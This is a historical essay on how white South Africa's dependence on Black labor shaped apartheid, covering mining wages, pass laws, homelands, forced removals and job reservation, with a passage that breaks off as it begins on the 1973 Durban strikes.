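# The end of apartheid and the leverage of a majority whose labor the rulers needed

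## Minority rule built on Black labor, 1886–1960

Apartheid was the system of racial classification, separation and white rule that South African governments enforced from 1948. The National Party, whose voters were mostly Afrikaners (Afrikaans-speaking descendants of Dutch and other European settlers), won that year's election and governed until 1994. Its main opponent was the African National Congress (ANC), a liberation movement that African professionals, clergy and chiefs founded in 1912. The government banned the ANC from 1960 to 1990. Between 1990 and 1994 the two sides negotiated an end to white rule, and in April 1994 South Africans of all races voted together for the first time.

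The government that conceded this had not lost a war. One explanation is that whites depended on the Black majority they ruled to work their mines, farms and factories. In *Forging Democracy from Below*, a comparison of South Africa with El Salvador, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood points out that the opponents in both countries depended on each other economically, unlike those in many civil wars. She argues that this made a negotiated end easier to reach. Did the rulers' need for Black labor help end their rule? If so, what follows for people whose rulers have no such need?

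Gold mining on the Witwatersrand, the ridge around Johannesburg also known as the Rand, began in 1886 and soon depended on African labor. Yet for more than seventy years afterwards, Africans mostly lost rights.

### Who lived there and who could vote

The state sorted people into four groups. "Coloured" was its term for people of mainly mixed descent, most of them in the Cape, and most of those it called Asian had family origins in India. "Black" covers Africans, Coloured people and Indians together. The official census tables published as *Population* give these figures for 1951, with the percentages worked out from them:

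| Group | People | Share of population | Share living in towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 8,560,083 | 67.6% | 28% |
| White | 2,641,689 | 20.8% | 79% |
| Coloured | 1,103,016 | 8.7% | 66% |
| Asian | 366,664 | 2.9% | 78% |

Most Africans still lived in the countryside, but this was changing fast. In 1936 whites outnumbered Africans in the towns, but by 1946 Africans outnumbered whites there.

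Christopher (2011) explains in *The Union of South Africa censuses 1911–1960* that only the size of the white population determined how many parliamentary seats each province received. The census office therefore counted only whites in 1918, 1926, 1931 and 1941.

From 1853, men of any race could vote in the Cape Colony if they met a low property qualification. The Helen Suzman Foundation's *A Long Walk To Universal Franchise In South Africa* describes how white politicians later restricted this franchise. They stopped counting communally held land toward the qualification in 1887, and in 1892 they tripled the property threshold and added a literacy test. When four British colonies formed the Union of South Africa in 1910, the Cape kept its qualified franchise, and about 15 percent of its electorate was not white. In the Transvaal and the Orange Free State only white men could vote, and Natal's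 electorate was 99 percent white. Only white men could sit in the Union's Parliament.

White women gained the vote in 1930. In 1936 Parliament moved the Cape's African voters to a separate roll, on which they chose three members of the lower house. The National Party took Coloured voters off the common roll in the 1950s, after enlarging the Senate to get a two-thirds majority. The seats for Africans' representatives ended in 1960. Voting rights for African and Coloured people shrank while more and more Africans came to work in white-owned industry.

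### Land, taxes and the supply of workers

In the nineteenth century, many African families had enough land to feed themselves and sell a surplus, so they had little reason to send men down a mine for low pay. Conquest took much of their land, and the Natives Land Act of 1913 then barred Africans from buying or renting land outside scheduled reserves, which made up about 7 percent of the country. A 1936 law allowed the reserves to grow to about 13 percent. Hut and poll taxes pushed even families that still had fields toward wage work, because the taxes were due in cash and many households got cash by sending someone to work for whites.

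A man who signed a labor contract committed a crime if he deserted before it ended. Pass laws, which required Africans to carry official permission to be in town, limited where he could look for better work. Wood calls this extra-economic coercion. The police and courts did much of the disciplining of workers that fear of unemployment does in an ordinary labor market, and employers earned more than they could have without this coercion.

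The mines relied on migrants in particular. Men came for a fixed term, lived in closed barracks called compounds and left their families in the reserves. Mine owners defended the wage by arguing that a miner did not have to support his family, because the family lived off its plot.

### Why mine owners held down African pay

The Witwatersrand had an enormous amount of gold, but most of it lay deep and in poor ore, so companies had to sink expensive shafts and crush a great deal of rock for each ounce. They could not raise prices to cover higher costs, because governments fixed the price of gold under the gold standard. They could sell any quantity at that price, so they had no reason to compete for customers and a strong reason to cooperate in holding down costs. They did so through the Chamber of Mines, their association, founded in 1889. According to Nattrass and Seekings (2010), in *The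 Economy and Poverty in the Twentieth Century in South Africa*, the Chamber recruited unskilled workers from all over southern Africa and set a "maximum average" wage that no mine could exceed for its African workers.

In *An Economic History of South Africa*, the economic historian Charles Feinstein calculated that doubling Black miners' wages would have cut the mines' dividends and taxes by almost two-thirds. Nattrass and Seekings report his conclusion that the mines could not raise Black miners' pay and remain minimally profitable. If the whole increase came out of dividends and taxes, the African wage bill must have equaled almost two-thirds of what shareholders and the treasury together received. A 10 percent raise would then have cost them 6 or 7 percent on average across rich and poor mines, but on the poorest mines even a small raise could have made the ore unprofitable to dig. Higher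 wages would also have reduced tax revenue, so the government had its own stake in keeping them low. Gold made up more than half of the country's exports.

I would be wrong, though, to treat low African pay as a fact of geology.

 

In 1921, white miners earned about twelve times as much as African miners. Although whites were a small minority of the workforce, their total pay exceeded that of all the African miners. As Nattrass and Seekings observe, the mines could have afforded to pay Africans more if they had been able to spend less on whites. African pay was the cost owners could control because African workers had no vote and no recognized union.

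Owners needed African workers at low wages, and keeping wages low took pass laws, criminal penalties for desertion and a ban on effective unions. A government elected by Africans would have been very unlikely to keep those measures. Dependence on Black labor therefore gave the white elite a strong reason to refuse Africans the vote, and it gave no one a reason to grant it until much later.

### The Rand Revolt of 1922

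Whites wanted to keep power but disagreed about how to use it. Mine owners wanted to recruit Africans freely and move them into better jobs at lower pay than whites received. White miners wanted a color bar, meaning laws and agreements that reserved the better jobs for them. Farmers, who paid less than the mines or the towns and kept losing workers to both, wanted the state to keep Africans on the land.

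The quarrel between owners and white miners turned into a small war in 1922. A weak pound had raised the sterling price of gold after the First World War, but the price then fell from £6.37 to £5.20 an ounce, according to The Heritage Portal's *Tracing the 1922 Strike*. South African History Online reports that white wages had meanwhile risen 60 percent since the war and Black wages 9 percent. In 1921 the president of an engineers' institute estimated that skilled Black workers could take over half of the white miners' jobs, saving £1 million a year. The Chamber announced a smaller plan to replace 2,000 semi-skilled whites.

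White miners struck in January 1922. By March armed strikers held parts of the Rand under the slogan "Workers of the World Unite and Fight for a White South Africa", and some of them massacred African miners and residents. Prime Minister Jan Smuts sent in thousands of troops with artillery, tanks and aircraft. *The 1922 Rand Revolt* (Money and van Zyl-Hermann, 2022) lists the names of 181 dead, though the list may be incomplete, and reports 4,750 arrests.

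The strikers lost, but within a few years they had most of what they had demanded. In 1924 white workers helped vote Smuts out. A coalition of the National Party and the Labour Party took over, wrote a color bar for the mines into law in 1926, and favored whites for government jobs at "civilized" wages. But the coalition needed taxes from the mines, so it was careful with them and left the low African wage alone.

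White miners could lose a strike because lower-paid workers were available to do much of their work. They used their votes to get what they had failed to win by striking, but African miners had no votes to use. The revolt also changed the Communist Party, which radicals from the white labor movement had founded in 1921. Disappointed in white workers, the party turned to organizing Black workers.

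### The 1946 strike and the three conditions of leverage

More than 70,000 African miners had struck in 1920, and police had forced them back to work. In 1941 a conference called by the ANC in the Transvaal set out to build an African Mine Workers' Union. The fullest account here, on South African History Online, was written in 1976 by the ANC's M. P. Naicker, who openly sided with the miners. The Chamber of Mines had a policy of not answering the union's letters. The union did receive a printed postcard saying that the matter was receiving attention, but the Chamber's secretary later testified that his office had sent it by mistake.

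In August 1946 the union called a strike for ten shillings (120 pence) a day. The basic rate had been 22 pence a shift before a wartime raise of 4 or 5 pence. According to another page of South African History Online, the Chamber replied that paying ten shillings would close marginal mines. It was probably right about a raise that large, but it had a weaker case for the 22 pence, which had hardly changed in a generation even though the price of gold rose after South Africa left the gold standard. In *Money with Dignity*, Breckenridge (1995) sees the start of 1933 as the turning point, after which owners and the state could profit from inflation while it reduced the real value of migrants' wages. A government commission had heard evidence of starvation in the reserves, yet in 1944 it still described the miner's wage as a supplement to his family's farming.

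By the government's count, 75,000 men stopped work on 12 August, though Naicker thought it was closer to 100,000. Police charged the strikers with batons and bayonets, opened fire and drove them back down the shafts. At one mine the men sat down underground, and police forced them up to the surface level by level. The official toll was nine dead and 1,248 wounded. The Press' *Police Fire on Strikers* (1946) reported that six men were crushed to death in a stampede at a single mine after police fired. The strike was over by 16 August, without any gains for the miners.

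So the country's most important industry depended on these men, and the state crushed their strike in five days. Leverage is the power to win concessions by threatening to withhold something that the other side needs and cannot cheaply replace. For workers facing a ruler, it rests on three conditions:

- The ruler needs the work.
- The ruler cannot cheaply replace the workers.
- The workers can withhold their work together.

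In 1946 nobody doubted that mine owners needed Black workers, but the owners could replace them more easily than the size of the workforce suggests. The jobs were mostly unskilled, and recruiters could draw on Mozambique, Basutoland (now Lesotho) and other territories. Owners had already recruited from much farther away after they halved African wages around the end of the South African War of 1899–1902. When tens of thousands of men stayed away, the owners shipped in more than 60,000 indentured workers from China.

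Acting together was even harder. Wartime rules, still in force in 1946, banned gatherings of more than twenty people on mine property without permission. During the miners' strike that year, police cut the strike committee off from the compounds, where managers told the men at each mine that everyone else had gone back to work. Black unions in Johannesburg called a general strike in support, but the unions were weak and only some workers joined. A miner who lost his job could also lose his right to be in town, so a striker risked being sent back to a reserve that could not feed him.

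African politics had begun to change before the 1946 strike, though Naicker wrote that the strike transformed it overnight. In *African politics and the Cape African franchise, 1926-1936*, Rich finds an earlier stimulus in the law of 1936, which took from educated Cape Africans the influence their votes had carried and pushed them toward a broader nationalism. The ANC became more militant after 1946. Its 1949 Programme of Action endorsed strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, and in 1950 its supporters joined stayaways, political general strikes in which workers stay at home. The government outlawed the Communist Party that year and the ANC in 1960.

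## Bantustans and pass laws: Black workers without citizenship, 1950–1986

The state could crush a miners' strike, but it could not keep Africans out of the towns while white employers there kept hiring them. African families who settled permanently in the towns would have a strong claim to a say in how the country was run. The National Party tried to eliminate that claim while keeping their labor by having Africans work in "white" South Africa as visitors. Whatever political rights they had would be limited to a bantustan, or homeland, a territory that the state assigned to an African ethnic group.

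Ministers were fairly open about relying on Black workers while denying them political rights. The South African Institute of Race Relations recorded in its 1955–56 survey that the prime minister thought complete territorial separation ideal but not practicable for the time being. The institute reported that Prime Minister Hendrik Verwoerd said in 1965 that "the crux of the policy of separation is political separation". He hoped to reduce the number of African workers in white areas gradually, but only whites would sit in Parliament in any case. *A Survey of Race Relations, 1967* summed up the National Party's position: Africans were in white areas only for the work they did there, and they could have no political rights and no right to stay permanently.

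*Apartheid and the Bantustans* (Evans, 2025) describes how officials improvised the bantustan policy over two decades under pressure from farmers, chiefs and foreign critics. In 1951 Verwoerd, then minister of native affairs, neither expected nor wanted self-governing homelands.

### A contract worker's year

Take a man in the Transkei, a reserve in the eastern Cape, who wanted a factory job in Johannesburg around 1970. He could not simply go and look for one. Influx control, the set of rules that let Africans live in towns only with official permission, worked on him roughly like this:

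1. He registered at a labor bureau in his home district and waited for an employer to ask for workers. Some recruiters came to choose the men themselves. One piece of advice to them was to make applicants run on the spot, which weeded out men with tuberculosis.
2. If the recruiter took him, he signed a contract for at most a year. An official recorded the job in his pass.
3. In Johannesburg he slept in a men's hostel. His wife and children had no right to join him, so they stayed in the Transkei and lived largely on what he sent.
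4. When the contract ended he had to go home and sign a new one, even if his employer wanted him back.
5. If he lost the job, he lost his permission to be in town. An official could "endorse him out" by stamping his pass with an order to leave, and the police could arrest him if he stayed.

Miners who went on strike in 1946 already risked losing their place in town. The labor bureaus extended that risk to factory workers, and employers could easily replace unskilled strikers with the men waiting at each bureau.

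Many people went to the towns without permission because the homelands had so little work. Police made about 12 million pass-law arrests between 1948 and the early 1980s, nearly a thousand a day. By then about a third of the country's prisoners were pass offenders.

### The Africans who could stay

Some Africans in town were not on yearly contracts. Section 10 of the main urban law, as Parliament amended it in 1952, barred Africans from staying more than 72 hours without permission but exempted some people. *Population Relocation and the Law* (Haysom and Armstrong, 1984) lists the main exemptions. A man could stay if he was born in the town, had worked for one employer for ten years, or had lived and worked there for fifteen. His wife and young children could usually live with him.

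Yearly contracts kept most migrants from reaching ten years of continuous service, because officials treated each trip home as a break. In 1983 the country's highest court rejected this interpretation and ruled for Tom Rikhoto, who had worked for one employer on yearly contracts for more than a decade.

Many in the National Party wanted to abolish Section 10 but, as Evans notes, never managed to. In 1977 the government got around it by redrawing a boundary so that KwaMashu, a township in Durban, fell inside the KwaZulu homeland. Some 200,000 people lost their Section 10 rights without moving.

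### Ten homelands and eight million foreigners

The homelands grew out of the old reserves, where a 1951 law had made the chiefs answerable to the white government. The Promotion of Bantu Self-Government Act of 1959 ("Bantu" was the official word for Africans) provided for self-government in separate ethnic territories, eventually ten. The government hurried the act through after Britain announced self-government for its neighboring territories of Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland. Ministers hoped that if tiny Swaziland could become a country, so could the Transkei. It also suited the ruling party to describe Africans as several small nations rather than one majority, because the white share of the population was falling.

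Verwoerd would not pay to make the reserves self-supporting. In 1955 the Tomlinson Commission, an official inquiry, had recommended heavy government investment in farming and industry there, but he refused to fund industry on anything like that scale. The homelands stayed poor and scattered, and their governments depended on money from Pretoria.

The Bantu Homelands Citizenship Act of 1970 made every African a citizen of a homeland, based on birth, language, family or residence. A woman born in Johannesburg could become a citizen of a place she had never seen. She also kept her South African citizenship unless her homeland became "independent", as Transkei did in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. By 1984, according to Haysom and Armstrong, eight million people, roughly a third of all Africans, had become foreigners in this way.

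A Black worker made a foreigner might keep the same job, but he had no right to look for work in South Africa. He kept any Section 10 rights he already had but could no longer earn them through long service, and officials could deport him without taking him to court.

### The removals

White dependence on Black labor protected Black people only while they were working. In General Circular 25 of 1967, the department in charge of African affairs told local officials whom to send to the homelands. Africans could stay in white areas only while they offered their labor there. The people the department classed as unproductive included the old, the unfit, widows and women with dependent children. Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals* quotes the circular as describing those no longer needed as "superfluous to the labor market".

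The standard count of removals comes from the Surplus People Project, which researchers set up in 1979 to study them. It estimated that the state had moved about 3.5 million people since 1960. Haysom and Armstrong reproduce its figures for the main categories, which add up to 3.3 million:

| Type of removal, 1960–1982 | People |
|---|---|
| Evictions from white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| Removals under the Group Areas Act | 834,000 |
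| Relocation of African townships | 730,000 |
| "Black spots" and homeland consolidation | 614,000 |

"Black spots" were African-owned land in areas the state had set aside for whites. Consolidation meant simplifying the homelands' borders. The Group Areas Act segregated towns by race, and officials used it mainly against Coloured and Indian people, so about a quarter of the removals had little to do with the homelands.

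Most farm evictions happened as white farmers mechanized or got rid of tenants. That has happened in many countries, as Overcoming Apartheid points out, but elsewhere evicted people could move to a town and look for work. In South Africa, influx control sent them to the homelands, where the population rose from 4.7 million in 1960 to 11.3 million in 1980.

The Project also interviewed households in 1980 and 1981, asking about jobs, income, deaths, daily meals and compensation in twelve places in the Cape, Natal and the Orange Free State. *Surplus People Project Survey 1980-1981* (Platzky and Walker, 2016) describes two questionnaires, one for families whom the state had already moved and one for families under threat of removal. Interviewers sometimes asked questions that did not apply, so some of the answers need to be read with care. The interviews can show what removal did to families,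 but they cannot produce a national total. The 3.5 million is an estimate, and it leaves out the millions whom officials moved within reserves in schemes to reorganize farming.

One of the twelve places was Onverwacht, in the Orange Free State. Murray reports in *Ethnic nationalism and structural unemployment* that it was bare grassland in May 1979. It soon became one of the largest resettlement slums in the country, with shacks, tents and numbered toilet stands. In July 1980 a work-seeker there asked how people could feed their families "when our hands are fastened like this".

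### Did homeland farming pay for low wages?

Harold Wolpe, a South African Marxist sociologist in exile, gave the best-known economic explanation of the system in 1972. Over the long run, wages have to cover the worker's own food, the raising of the children who will replace him, and his care when he is sick or old. If his family in the reserve grows part of its food and does the caring, his employer can leave those costs out of the wage. If a family needs 100 rand a month and its plot yields 40 rand's worth of food, the employer can pay 60 and still find workers a generation later. Mine owners had used much the same argument to defend low pay, but Wolpe used it to condemn segregation, which he said kept the reserves going because they subsidized employers.

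Evans writes that by the 1930s, reserve farming had widely collapsed and families there relied heavily on money sent home by migrant workers. Plots that yielded almost nothing could not have subsidized those workers' wages.

The collapse of reserve farming refutes the simple version of the thesis but not Wolpe's, which took that collapse into account. He thought that reserve farming had subsidized wages in the earlier period of segregation, and that apartheid was the response to its decline. Once the plots could no longer feed families, workers had reason to demand higher pay, and the state used pass laws and police to hold wages down.

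The removals also fit his account of apartheid better than the simple version, because a government that wanted family plots to hold down wages would not have cleared Kwapitela, a Black-owned farm in Natal. Most households there lived on wages but also grew crops and grazed animals, which Haysom and Armstrong call a vital supplement. In July 1981 officials arrived with 80 trucks and took the residents to a camp 70 kilometers away, which the government had named Compensation. Each family got a tin hut and a latrine, but had no fields and no public transport to a job.

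Later historians have found that white farmers lobbied harder for the policy than the mines did. This is a more serious problem for Wolpe, who put the mines' need for cheap labor at the center of his explanation. Harvey Feinberg found no evidence of a mining lobby behind the Land Act of 1913. From the 1920s and 1930s the gold mines also recruited more of their workers in Mozambique and Malawi, partly to avoid competing with other South African employers.

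The demand for cheap labor explains the pass laws better than it explains homeland citizenship. For decades, mine owners had paid very low wages to Africans who were legally South African. Making them foreigners made it easier for officials to deport them, but the government used it mainly to answer their demand for a vote in Parliament.

### Why the plan failed

Influx control probably held back a good deal of migration, even though Nattrass and Seekings count 2.2 million urban Africans in 1951 and 5.6 million in 1980. The whole African population grew almost as fast. If the 11.3 million people in the homelands in 1980 were 54 percent of all Africans, as Haysom and Armstrong report, there were about 21 million Africans altogether. About 27 percent of them lived in town, compared with about 26 percent in 1951. The two counts may not define a town in the same way, and redrawn borders like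 the one at KwaMashu make the homeland share look larger.

But the government could not make whites need fewer Africans. White employers had far more African workers in town in 1980 than in 1951, and it became harder to pretend that these workers were visitors. Treating them as visitors also cost factories money. A mine could send a shoveler home after a year and quickly train a replacement, but a factory lost the value of its training if a machine operator did not come back. By the 1970s, according to the South African History Archive's *Tightening the noose with labour reforms*, manufacturers were calling for semi-skilled Black workers.

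Business complained much less about the removals, because officials mostly moved people whom employers did not need. People without jobs, such as widows in resettlement camps, had no labor to withhold, so any leverage belonged to the workers with jobs in town.

Homeland citizenship also depended on other governments recognizing the homelands as countries, and none did. Evans warns against seeing this as inevitable. For years leaders in Britain and the United States refused to rule out recognition, and Israel was a prominent supporter of the homeland governments. But foreign hostility to apartheid grew, especially after protests spread in 1976. Almost everyone outside the South African government regarded a Transkei citizen working in Johannesburg as a South African without a vote. Even Transkei's leaders broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa in 1978 in a quarrel over land, though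 they still depended on its money.

### From Riekert to repeal, 1979–1986

In 1979 the Riekert Commission, an official inquiry into influx control, proposed that the government accept Africans who had lived and worked in town for a long time (ten years or more, by SAHA's account) as permanent residents. They would get better access to jobs and housing, while people from the homelands would find it harder to enter the towns. Haysom and Armstrong observe that even the accepted residents remained political outsiders.

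The concession went to the workers whom employers would have found hardest to replace, as one would expect if those workers' leverage partly explained it. It was also an attempt to divide urban workers from migrants while Black unions were growing. Because strikes and unrest were also putting pressure on the government, we cannot tell from Riekert's proposals how much employers' needs mattered on their own.

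Communities increasingly refused to move. Officials never carried out plans to remove up to two million more people, and homeland residents kept coming to town with or without permission. In 1986 Parliament passed the Abolition of Influx Control Act, which repealed the pass laws.

Officials kept some control over where Africans lived. Henrard, in *The Internally Displaced in South Africa*, describes how they had turned during the 1980s from moving whole communities to keeping individuals out by administrative means. They could still use the laws against squatting and trespass, and in 1983 Parliament had raised the maximum penalty for trespass to two years in prison. Another 1986 law restored South African citizenship to some people living permanently outside the four independent homelands, but most of those who had lost it remained foreigners. Africans who were still legally South African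 could now look for work in a town without asking an official, but they still could not vote for Parliament.

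## Skill shortages, a shrinking white share and the end of reserved jobs, 1960–1985

The color bar, or job reservation, kept even Africans who had permission to live in a town out of skilled jobs and many semi-skilled ones, regardless of their ability. By the 1960s the growing economy was creating more jobs than whites could fill, and employers gave Africans more and more of the work. If the need for Black labor could undo apartheid without strikes or sanctions, one would expect to see that happen in these jobs.

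### How whites reserved jobs

The mines had had a legal color bar since 1926, and in 1956 Parliament allowed the government to impose one in any other industry. According to Timm and Thobe (2024), in *An Analysis of Labour Market Discrimination in Apartheid South Africa*, the minister of labor appointed a tribunal, which could recommend reserving particular work for one race. He could then make the recommendation law, even if employers and unions had agreed on something else. In the clothing industry the government reserved four kinds of job for whites, although only 22 percent of the industry's workers were white by then.

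White unions could also keep Black workers out of jobs without a decree, by bargaining for minimum wages high enough to price them out, as Econ3x3's *Decades on, the labour distortions of apartheid persist* (2026) explains. Suppose a white worker wanted 40 rand a week and an African worker would do the same job for 15. If the agreement set the wage at 40 for both, the employer saved nothing by hiring the African worker, who had usually received worse schooling.

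These agreements probably mattered more than the decrees. Research reported in Econ3x3 compared the old rules with payroll and tax records from 2012 to 2018. The misallocation of labor (workers stuck in less productive firms while more productive ones lacked staff) was still 4 to 14 percent higher where the government had enforced the rules most heavily. The minimum wages had distorted more industries and regions than any other restriction.

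### Too few whites

Whites made up 21 percent of the population in 1951, roughly 16 percent in 1980 and around 13 percent in 1990. The African population was about two and a half times as large in 1980 as in 1951. To keep pace, the white population would have had to reach about 6.5 million by 1980, but it reached about 4.5 million.

The economy roughly tripled between 1948 and 1970. Moll, in *South Africa after apartheid*, describes a constant shortage of skills, which the country met at great expense by importing skilled whites and training incompetent ones. He suspects that the limits on Black workers' skills slowed growth more than any other part of apartheid.

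The army needed the same white men. From 1967 the government conscripted all fit young white men, and by 1977 they served for two years, leaving employers without them for that time. But the state relied on Africans as well as whites to enforce apartheid. *African Advancement Under Apartheid* (Crankshaw, 1995) groups rank-and-file soldiers, police, prison warders, firefighters and security guards in one category, and about half of them were African in both 1965 and 1990.

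The government also needed staff for the schools and hospitals that served the growing African population in the towns, and it trained Africans for these jobs. By 1990, 54 percent of schoolteachers and 43 percent of nurses were African. African schooling expanded but remained unequal. The Bantu Education Act of 1953 had put African schools under state control, with little money and a curriculum aimed at simple jobs. In 1982, Crankshaw notes, 85 percent of African teachers outside the independent homelands had no teaching diploma beyond the final school exam, compared with 3 percent of white teachers.

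### Splitting the artisan's trade

Factories were short of artisans, skilled workers who had served an apprenticeship. Employers split up the artisans' work rather than apprentice Africans, because white unions would have fought that.

Engineering firms had already done this during the Second World War, when many white artisans were away. According to an account quoted in Nattrass's *Wages, Profits and Apartheid* (1990), an artisan had previously carried out a whole series of operations himself. Firms now bought single-purpose lathes and arranged the factory so that each operator usually repeated one operation. One artisan directed several of these operators, most of whom were not white.

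In the late 1960s employers campaigned to do the same across the skilled trades. White unions were strong enough to refuse, so employers had to offer white workers something in return. Nattrass and Seekings write that firms often could not introduce mass production until they could promote their white artisans to better-paid jobs as supervisors or managers. South Africans called the result a "floating" color bar, because Africans moved into better jobs while whites moved up ahead of them.

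Crankshaw measured this with the Manpower Surveys, in which the government asked employers every two years how many people of each race they employed in some 600 occupations. The surveys left out farms, domestic servants and, once they became "independent", four of the homelands. He found these African shares of employment:

| Type of job | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, nurses and other semi-professionals | 24% (1965) | 41% (1990) |
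| Routine office and sales work | 15% (1965) | 31% (1990) |
| Supervisors and foremen | 13% (1965) | about 30% (1989) |
| Artisans and apprentices | 2% (1977) | 19% (1990) |

Africans advanced much faster in offices than in the skilled trades, even though both needed similar amounts of schooling. Employers could not split a clerk's job the way they split an artisan's, so when they ran out of white clerks they hired Black ones. Hardly any Africans became artisans until after 1979, when the Wiehahn Commission, an official inquiry into labor law, recommended abolishing job reservation. The government had withdrawn its last reservation decree by 1984, though the mines' separate color bar lasted a few years longer.

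Few whites seem to have lost by this. The number of white artisans peaked at 228,000 in 1971 and fell to about 190,000 by 1990, but Crankshaw found no matching rise in whites doing less skilled work, apart from security jobs. He concludes that the artisans or their children had moved into higher-level jobs. In 1990 only 3 percent of managers and 11 percent of professionals were African.

### Why white workers stopped resisting

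White semi-skilled workers had demanded job reservation. Mariotti argues in *Labor Markets in South Africa During Apartheid* (2009) that the color bar was already weakening in the late 1960s and early 1970s, because better-educated whites no longer needed semi-skilled jobs. The more common explanation is that unrest and foreign pressure forced the change from the mid-1970s.

Her reasoning starts from a model of a factory that employs unskilled, semi-skilled and skilled workers. Timm and Thobe set out the equations, one of which comes down to this:

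skilled wage ÷ semi-skilled wage = k × (semi-skilled workers ÷ skilled workers)^(1 − ρ)

Here k stands for how productive the two kinds of worker are, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when one kind can more easily do the work of the other. If ρ is 0.5 and the number of semi-skilled workers doubles, the skilled wage rises by about 41 percent relative to the semi-skilled one. So a white machine operator has good reason to keep Africans off the machines. But if his son becomes a skilled worker, the son gains when Africans take those jobs, at least relative to the machine operators.

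Mariotti tested this with the 1970 and 1980 censuses and the Manpower Surveys. Afrikaners had been the less educated white group, but their schooling had improved greatly. In 1970, 68 percent of the oldest Afrikaans-speaking workers had eight or nine years of school, while 60 percent of the youngest had ten years and another 29 percent had twelve. The share of white workers in skilled jobs rose from 16.7 percent in 1969 to 26.5 percent in 1985, and the extra pay for skilled work did not fall during the 1970s even though more whites were doing it.

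She also scored occupations from 17 for farm workers to 90 for judges. The average score for African workers rose from 27 to 31 during the 1970s. Better schooling accounted for two-thirds of the Afrikaners' rise but less than a fifth of the Africans'. The most likely explanation for the rest of the Africans' rise is the opening of jobs that whites were leaving.

I find the economic argument more convincing than the dating. The 1973 strikes and the 1976 Soweto uprising both fell between the 1970 and 1980 censuses, so comparing those censuses cannot separate their effects from those of white schooling. The employers' campaign of the late 1960s and the peak in white artisans in 1971 do support an early start. But the skilled trades opened to Africans only after 1979, when employers and the government were also under pressure from Black workers.

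Mariotti does not claim that whites had become more tolerant. *Labour markets during apartheid in South Africa* (2011), the published version of her study, finds little evidence that segregation at work declined. Crankshaw reports that in a car factory researchers visited in 1985, 96 percent of the machine operators were African and every artisan was white.

 

Unequal schooling could now do much to keep Africans out of better jobs, as the law had done. Mariotti estimated what jobs Africans would have held if employers had rewarded their schooling and other measured characteristics as they rewarded those of whites. Differences in these characteristics accounted for 76 percent of the gap in occupational rank in 1970 and 88 percent in 1980. The unexplained share, which includes discrimination by employers and the law, fell by half. But the state had given Africans worse schools, so apartheid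 was largely responsible for the explained share too.

### Would growth dissolve apartheid?

Michael O'Dowd, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, had predicted much of this in a 1966 essay. liberalism.co.za's *Michael O'Dowd* summarizes his argument that whites would be unable to fill all the responsible and skilled posts as their share of the population fell. Job reservation would come to look absurd and fall away, employers' need for skilled Black workers would lead to better Black schools, and the limits on where Africans could live and work would disappear. He expected industrialization to end in democracy.

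Marxist historians thought this naive. Martin Legassick argued that moving Africans into better jobs just adapted racial inequality to a changing economy, since whites moved up even further. Stanley Trapido wrote that Africans who took over parts of white jobs still earned African wages. In the early 1970s the evidence favored them, because the gap between white and African pay had widened in the 1960s. Then the liberal scholar Merle Lipton produced figures showing that the gap had narrowed between 1964 and 1974. Legassick and a colleague disputed her wage data. They also pointed out, correctly in Crankshaw's view, that she had not shown Africans moving up in a way that eroded the color bar.

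The Marxists were right about the floating color bar, but the data on profits fit their theory less well. If apartheid existed to serve capitalists, profits should have taken a growing share of output. Nattrass found that they did in manufacturing from 1948 to 1955, while African wages fell by about 2 percent a year and white wages rose at about the same rate. After 1955 the profit share mostly declined.

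The economists Anton Lowenberg and William Kaempfer see apartheid as a set of regulations that took wealth from Black people and from white owners of mines and factories and gave it to white workers and farmers, who had more votes. *An Economic Theory of Apartheid* (Lowenberg 1989) treats the amount of apartheid as rising or falling with its cost and with the influence of these groups. Walter Williams, in a sympathetic review of Lowenberg and Kaempfer's book for the Independent Institute, reports their view that whites gave up power because apartheid had become too expensive.

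This fits the color bar well, since white workers needed it less once they had moved into better jobs, but it fits the mines less well. Mine owners hated the color bar but depended on the pass laws and compounds that kept African wages low, so apartheid helped them as well as hurting them.

Lipton and her critics also disagreed about who had pushed for reform. Under the test she proposed, the liberals were right if pressure from within the white elite, especially from business, drove the reforms after 1970, and the Marxists were at least partly right if business changed its mind only when others forced it to. She cites surveys in which the share of Afrikaners who accepted Black people in the same jobs as whites rose from 38 percent in 1970 to 62 percent in 1978. But Pretorius, in *Inspiration and disappointment*, objects that she never shows that attitudes changed before policy did, and that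 by "business" she sometimes means an industry association and sometimes one liberal tycoon. The sociologist Edward Webster argued against O'Dowd that Black workers had forced managers to change.

### The economy slows before sanctions

South Africa's economy grew by 5 percent a year in the 1960s, 3 percent in the 1970s and 1.5 percent in the 1980s, according to Nattrass and Seekings. In the 1980s the population grew faster than the economy, so output per person fell. Sanctions and the township revolt worsened the slowdown in the 1980s, but it had begun well before the debt crisis of 1985.

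Manufacturers' profit rates fell steadily through the boom of the 1960s, when factory output grew by almost 9 percent a year, and kept falling into the early 1980s. From the mid-1950s, wages rose faster than output per worker, and each rand invested in machinery and buildings produced less than before. A 1967 law added to manufacturers' costs by limiting how many Africans they could employ in some industries and cities.

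It is hard to say how much of this was due to apartheid. High tariffs also let inefficient factories survive, and around 1970 it cost 50 percent more to make a car in South Africa than in the United States. Much of Latin America slowed down in the 1980s too. Still, a country that wasted most of its people's abilities was bound to grow more slowly. Nattrass and Seekings cite a calculation by Moll that the economy would have been 50 percent larger by 1973 if its productivity had grown as fast as Brazil's.

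### Better jobs without the vote

Employers could relieve much of the skills shortage by training Africans and letting them do the work. This gave whites a reason to drop job reservation, and by the mid-1980s they largely had. It gave them much less reason to share political power. A white artisan who let Africans take over his work could become a foreman, but white voters had no higher position to move into if they let Africans outvote them. As the white share of the population fell, reserved jobs became less practical and a common vote became more threatening to whites.

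*A theory of discriminatory institutions, with applications to apartheid* (Choy 2024) models a dominant group that holds all political power and reserves some jobs for itself, choosing ones that complement the work it leaves to others. As long as the group leaves some work open, its wages rise with the number of people it oppresses. White workers in that position would want more Black workers but would still have no economic reason to let them vote.

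The new jobs did change what Black workers could do for themselves. Employers could not replace striking machine operators as quickly as unskilled men.

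## Strikes and independent Black unions, 1973–1990

Black workers rarely struck in the 1960s. From 1962 to 1968 officials apparently never recorded more than 2,000 African strikers in a year. African union membership fell from 150,000 in 1945 to about 16,000 in 1969, according to *The Durban Strikes 1973* (Turner 2023), the main study of the Durban strikes. This quiet period ended in early 1973, when more than 60,000 workers stopped work in and around the port of Durban, although it was illegal for Africans to strike.

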